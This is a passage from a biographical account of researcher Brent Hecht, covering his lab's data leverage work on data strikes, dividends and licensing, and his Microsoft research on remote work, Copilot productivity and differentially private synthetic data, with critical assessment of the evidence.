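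They acknowledged that people with time, fast internet connections and technical skill can use these levers most easily, and that such people tend to be privileged already. Hate groups could use the levers too. Public resources such as Wikipedia present a particular difficulty, because vandalizing them would hurt readers everywhere, while improving them would most help the companies that can afford to train large AI models. *Data Leverage* made this point about GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

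The strike and contribution results came from simulations, which is the largest limitation of the evidence. Simulations can estimate how much a system's performance would change, but they cannot show whether enough people would take part or whether a company would give in. Vincent and colleagues left the effects on revenue and company behavior to future research.

### The claim to have originated these ideas

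Hecht writes on his website that his lab "originated ideas like" data strikes, data dividends and data leverage. This claim is better supported for some of these ideas than for others.

Vincent and Hecht used the term "data leverage" in the title of a 2020 conference paper, and a 2021 framework defined it. Vincent and colleagues write that the concept is "heavily informed" by earlier work on data as labor. In 2018 Eric Posner and Glen Weyl called for "data unions" that would negotiate with technology companies for the people who supply their data. The same year, Imanol Arrieta Ibarra, Jaron Lanier, Weyl and others argued that companies should treat data as labor and pay for it, rather than as "exhaust" from people's use of technology.

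The lab worked out and tested how a data strike might perform. The 2019 paper opens by referring to growing calls for such strikes, so the basic idea already existed. The claim that the lab originated the idea is weakest for data dividends, which are payments to the public from the profits made with its data. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, proposed one in February 2019, and Vincent and Hecht's paper on the subject came later that year. "Developed and tested" would describe the lab's part in all three better than "originated".

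### Hanlin Li and the later papers

Li studied whether people would take part. In 2018 she and Hecht published a browser tool to support online boycotts. In a survey she led the following year, half of respondents were interested in changing or stopping their use of a company's products in protest, and 30 percent said they were already doing so. But people find it harder to stop using a service than to say they would, and they may leave their data behind when they go. *Data Leverage* cites a study of the dating app Grindr, in which only a minority of those who deleted the app had tried to close their accounts or remove their data.

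In a 2022 paper, Li, Hecht and Stevie Chancellor estimated that Reddit's volunteer moderators together worked at least 466 hours a day in 2020, which would have cost $3.4 million a year at typical American rates.

*Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2022) returned to the concerns of the FCA proposal. Its first author, Danish Contractor, had co-written that proposal, and his co-authors on the paper included Hecht, Vincent and Li. A behavioral use license lets people use software or an AI model but forbids particular uses, such as certain kinds of surveillance. Ethical guidelines are hard to enforce, whereas a developer can sue someone who breaks a license, provided the developer finds out about the violation and is willing to go to court.

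By this time Hecht worked at Microsoft, where he also advises on data markets, but he continued to publish with his former students. *The Dimensions of Data Labor* (2023), led by Li, described six ways that the work of producing data varies, including whether people know they are producing it, whether they know what it is for, how easily others could replace them, and whether the resulting technology threatens their livelihoods. An artist whose pictures train an image generator, for example, has far more at stake than someone whose clicks improve a search engine.

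In *A Canary in the AI Coal Mine* (2024), Heila Precel, Allison McDonald, Hecht and Vincent examined common training datasets for large language models and found that Jewish Americans had written roughly 2 to 6.5 times their proportionate share of the content. They predicted that these writers could suffer disproportionately if AI replaced their paid work, and presented the case as an early warning for other groups.

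Vincent is now an assistant professor of computing science at Simon Fraser University in British Columbia and still works on data leverage. In a 2025 position paper, he, Matthew Prewitt and Li argued that journalists, researchers, artists and other producers of information should be able to bargain collectively with AI companies over the terms on which their work is used.

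## Applied science at Microsoft with Jaime Teevan, from 2019

Hecht joined Microsoft in 2019 as Director of Applied Science in Experiences and Devices, the division that develops Office, Teams and other everyday software. His CV lists him as a Partner from 2023, which at Microsoft is a senior rank, not an ownership stake as in a law firm. As of September 2026, Microsoft lists his title as Partner Director of Applied Science.

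Hecht leads a team of researchers inside a product division. Microsoft Research, where he was an intern in 2010, is a separate organization that does much of the company's academic work. Applied scientists usually start from a problem with a product or its customers, and their findings may lead to a new feature or a company policy as well as a paper. Jaime Teevan, who had co-supervised his internship, was the division's chief scientist. She had just moved from Microsoft Research to the product teams when the pandemic began.

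Teevan interviewed Hecht for a Microsoft Research podcast (2021). He described their job as helping part of the company understand the value of research and use it to innovate "quickly and responsibly". He did not explain on the podcast or on his website why he had moved to Microsoft.

### How the New Future of Work initiative began

Microsoft sent staff home from its headquarters in Redmond, Washington, in March 2020, earlier than most large American employers. Teevan feared that the company would cut research to save money. Hecht was worried too, and wrote a page or two summarizing studies of earlier downturns, in which companies that invested in research had recovered much better than those that did not. He had responded similarly to the 2016 US election, by writing a research agenda on problems it had exposed, such as misinformation and poor e-mail security.

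Engineers and executives were meanwhile emailing the pair many questions about remote work. Over a weekend, the pair put up an internal web page that listed existing research and the groups working on each topic. Within about two weeks the effort, which Hecht called chaos "that we then organized", had grown into an initiative at first named the Future of Remote Work.

The initiative grew to about 50 projects. Data scientists analyzed records of how people used Microsoft's software, other researchers interviewed customers, and the human resources department ran surveys. One researcher in the Office group ran a diary study for a year. The teams first studied Microsoft's own employees, then small businesses, workers in India and Europe, new hires, and the particular difficulties women faced. They met every week or two and combined their findings by topic into six documents. About 100 people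 were heavily involved, and roughly 1,000 received the newsletter.

Hecht, Teevan and the economist Sonia Jaffe edited the first New Future of Work report, which Microsoft published in 2021. Hecht and Teevan believed the initiative was the largest cross-company research effort in Microsoft's history. That is plausible, but they were judging an initiative they had founded. Their best evidence of its influence was that its members took part when human resources wrote Microsoft's post-pandemic work policies. Hecht also said the findings had shaped products and supported a broader idea of productivity software, which would help people protect time to concentrate or stop work at the end of the day.

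Hecht acknowledged that many researchers in product groups went straight to customers without checking what earlier studies had found, even though Microsoft Research had studied remote work for about 30 years. He wanted to train them to use that literature and, in return, to learn interviewing methods from them.

### Advice on hybrid work

By June 2021, vaccinated employees were returning to offices, and companies wanted to know how often people should come in. Hecht recommended two to three days a week, preferably three. Job satisfaction appeared to peak around that level, and working relationships seemed to suffer little unless people spent more than half their time at home.

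A team that comes in for three days should spend at least two of them in the office together, since many of the benefits depend on colleagues being there. A new employee who comes in to an empty office "might as well be at home". Hecht compared choosing whether to come in to wearing a mask, because the choice also affects other people, and advised managers to consider the effects on the team and the whole company.

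This was reasonable advice given limited evidence. Hecht acknowledged that researchers knew much more about fully remote work. His claim about relationships was based on "at least one" decent study. He also drew on older research and on companies in China, where many people had already been splitting their time for a year. He predicted that work arrangements would become more varied and that hybrid work would surge, but did not try to forecast the details.

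### What remote work did to collaboration

The best-known study from this period is *The effects of remote work on collaboration among information workers*, which Longqi Yang, David Holtz and colleagues published in Nature Human Behaviour in September 2021. Yang was on Hecht and Teevan's team. Hecht was the tenth of its 11 authors and Teevan was the last.

The researchers used data on the e-mails, calendars, messages, calls and working hours of 61,182 Microsoft employees in the United States during the first half of 2020. To separate the effects of the move to remote work in March 2020 from the pandemic's other effects, such as school closures, they used employees who had already been working remotely as a comparison group. They estimated the pandemic's general effects from the changes in this group, and attributed the rest of the change among former office workers to remote work.

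Yang and colleagues found that company-wide remote work made collaboration more static and more siloed. Employees added fewer new contacts and dropped fewer old ones. The share of collaboration time they spent with people in other groups fell by about a quarter from its pre-pandemic level. They relied more on e-mail and messages and less on live conversation. The researchers warned that these changes could make it harder for new information to spread through the company.

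Some employees had colleagues who switched to remote work, while others had colleagues who were already remote, so the team could also separate the effect of an employee's own switch from the effect of colleagues' switches. Both affected how the employee communicated. This finding supports Hecht's comparison with masks better than anything he cited on the podcast.

The large sample and the comparison group make this much stronger evidence than a survey. But the study covers only one technology company in the first months of an emergency, before anyone had time to develop better habits. The researchers also had to assume that the pandemic affected established remote workers and former office workers in much the same way. They measured communication, but not whether Microsoft's employees had fewer good ideas or made worse software.

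A 2023 paper by Yanqiu Tao, Yang and colleagues, on which Hecht was the sixth of seven authors, estimated the effect of remote work on greenhouse gas emissions. Someone who worked entirely from home could have a work-related carbon footprint up to 54 percent smaller than someone who worked entirely in an office. The reduction was 11 to 29 percent for two to four days a week at home and only about 2 percent for one day. Emissions from computers and internet use made little difference. Office energy use and travel other than commuting mattered much more, so a company that heats its whole office while half its staff work from home loses much of the benefit.

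### Testing Microsoft's own AI tools

In 2023 Microsoft began selling Copilot, an assistant built into its office software. It uses large language models to write drafts, summarize meetings and find information. That December, Cambon, Hecht and colleagues (2023) brought together the company's early studies of Copilot in *Early LLM-based Tools for Enterprise Information Workers Likely Provide Meaningful Boosts to Productivity*. Hecht was the second of 22 named authors, and Teevan was the last.

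In most of the studies, the researchers gave people typical office tasks and compared those who had Copilot with those who did not. People with Copilot were 29 percent faster on a set of searching, writing and summarizing tasks, usually without a significant loss of quality. They caught up on a missed meeting nearly four times as fast. In a separate survey of 297 early users, 70 percent said Copilot made them more productive, and users estimated it saved them an average of 1.2 hours a week. People who had used Copilot were willing to pay more for it than people who had not.

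Microsoft was testing its own products, and the research initiative's stated aim was to "measure and accelerate" the gains from them. The randomized comparisons guard against some kinds of bias, but the company chose which tasks to study. Cambon and colleagues acknowledged that they had concentrated on tasks where language models were most likely to help. The survey is weaker evidence, since people who join an early trial tend to be enthusiasts and may not notice the time they spend correcting mistakes.

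Experiments outside Microsoft had produced similar results. In 2023, for example, Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang found that people using ChatGPT for professional writing tasks worked faster and produced better texts. But these experiments had the same limitation, because participants did a single task that suited the tool, while most jobs also include tasks that do not. Microsoft's follow-up report, *Generative AI in Real World Workplaces* (2024), called the existing research limited because it consisted mainly of laboratory studies.

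Companies in Copilot's pilot program could buy licenses for only a small share of their workers, which made a better test possible. Researchers had the companies assign the licenses at random and keep to the assignment for six months. The experiment covered 7,137 workers at 66 companies, and Microsoft's software recorded what they did. Workers with licenses could choose whether to use Copilot. According to results published in 2025, those who used it spent about two fewer hours a week on e-mail in the second half of the experiment and worked less outside normal hours. The researchers detected no change in the number or mix of tasks people did.

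The time savings reported in 2023 therefore seem to have been real, at least for e-mail. It is less clear that they made companies more productive, because software logs cannot show the quality of people's work or how they used the time they saved.

Evidence from outside Microsoft was less encouraging. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard combined surveys of 25,000 Danish workers with official employment records. Users of AI chatbots reported saving about 3 percent of their time on average, and the researchers found no significant effect on anyone's pay or recorded hours. That saving is a little over an hour in a 37-hour week, close to what Copilot's early users had estimated. The 29 percent figure is much higher mostly because it applies only to selected tasks. All these studies examined tools from 2023 and 2024, so they are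 a poor guide to the much more capable systems of 2026.

### The later New Future of Work reports

Microsoft has published a New Future of Work report every year since 2021, and the subject has moved from the pandemic to hybrid work and then to AI. Teevan joked that each introduction announced that work had changed forever. She now thinks the reports all describe one long shift in how digital technology supports people's work.

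Microsoft describes Hecht as a co-leader of the initiative, but his role in its reports has changed. He was one of three editors in 2021 and one of 11 in 2023. Butler, Vorvoreanu and colleagues' *Microsoft New Future of Work Report 2024* lists him among several dozen authors. The latest edition, Butler, Jaffe and colleagues' *New Future of Work Report 2025*, lists him sixth of more than 50. It would be wrong to attribute any particular finding in these later reports to him.

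The 2025 edition surveys research from inside and outside the company, and is more cautious about AI than the 2023 productivity report. Microsoft Research's blog post about it, *New Future of Work* (2026), is subtitled "AI is driving rapid change, uneven benefits". In *Ideas*, a podcast about the report, Teevan, Jenna Butler and colleagues cited a German survey in which 38 percent of respondents used AI at work, with large differences between industries. The benefits depended on people's tasks, how they solved problems, and even whether they expected the tool to help. Butler, who studies software engineers, said that AI had taken over much of their routine coding and left them with more of the hard problems they enjoy, but that some were now close to burnout because they never got a rest from those problems.

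### Private data and AI for groups

Hecht lists "differentially-private synthetic data" first among his team's work for Microsoft. Synthetic data is artificial data that resembles real data, such as invented e-mails with the same patterns as a company's real ones. Engineers can use it to train or test software without reading anyone's e-mail. But synthetic data is not automatically private, because a model trained on real e-mails may reproduce pieces of them.

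Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much the output can reveal about any one person. Suppose that D and D′ are two datasets that are identical except that one person's records are missing from D′. A randomized procedure M is differentially private if, for every set of possible outputs S and whichever of the two datasets comes first,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. If ε is 0.1, including someone's records can make any result at most about 10.5 percent more likely, so an observer learns very little about whether that person was in the data. If ε is 1, the result can become up to about 2.7 times as likely. Many practical systems use a slightly looser version that allows a small probability of exceeding the limit.

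A common way to produce such text is to train a language model on the private documents while capping the influence of each one and adding random noise at every step. The model then generates new documents, which keep the privacy guarantee however people use them. But the noise tends to hide rare patterns before common ones, so the synthetic data may represent small groups badly, a version of the problem Hecht studied in his doctoral work.

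His team also trains models for what he calls multi-party reasoning. Most chatbots talk to one person at a time, but an assistant in a group conversation has to keep track of who said what, notice when people want different things, and judge when to stay silent. Hecht's profile also mentions "goal-driven" AI, and he has worked on measuring the business value of AI. Neither his profile nor his website describes the methods or results of the current projects.

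In *Targeted Training for Multi-Organization Recommendation* (2023), Kiran Tomlinson, Mengting Wan and colleagues, including Hecht and Teevan, studied software that makes recommendations to users in many different companies. A single model trained on everyone's data can work badly for some companies, while small companies have too little data for a model of their own. The researchers instead trained the model only on data from the organizations whose data was cleanest and most typical. In many cases this improved a standard measure of accuracy by 10 to 15 percent.

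Few people rate their conversations with a chatbot, which makes AI's value harder to measure. In a 2024 paper with Hecht and Teevan as its last two authors, Ying-Chun Lin, Jennifer Neville and colleagues gave a language model examples of satisfied and dissatisfied users and had it identify signs of each, such as thanking the chatbot or repeating a question. The model then used those signs to score new conversations. Developers can read the list of signs to see why a conversation scored badly, which they could not do with an ordinary classifier. A conversation can still score well if the user was satisfied with a wrong answer.

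### Advising Microsoft on data

Hecht has argued for data leverage while working for one of the largest technology companies. He describes himself as one of the first scholars to "raise alarms" about AI's use of data without consent or compensation, and in the next paragraph mentions advising Microsoft on data markets and on estimating the value of data. He does not discuss any conflict between these warnings and his advisory work.

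He seems to think the interests of the two sides can be reconciled. He writes that giving people control over their data serves the "long-term sustainability" of AI as well as the people themselves. If writers and volunteers get nothing from AI companies, they may stop producing the material that future models need. That would give a company that plans for the long term good reason to pay them.

The two sides still have opposing interests over the price. A company can estimate what a set of data is worth by training a model with and without it and comparing the results. Vincent, Hecht and Sen used essentially the same method to simulate data strikes. They found diminishing returns, so a buyer could offer each contributor almost nothing on the grounds that one more person's data adds little. Contributors who bargained as a group could instead point to what the model would lose if they all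 withdrew. Differential privacy does not resolve this conflict, because it protects people from exposure without giving them payment or a say in what a model is for. It also limits the effect of any one person's records, so one person's withdrawal would make little difference to the model.

Hecht has criticized the industry in print while working at Microsoft, and he published most of his work on data leverage after joining the company. His 2024 paper with Precel, McDonald and Vincent, whose title refers to the "intellectual property dispossession" involved in training language models, appeared months after The New York Times sued Microsoft and OpenAI for training models on its articles. His advice inside the company is harder to assess because Microsoft has not made it public.
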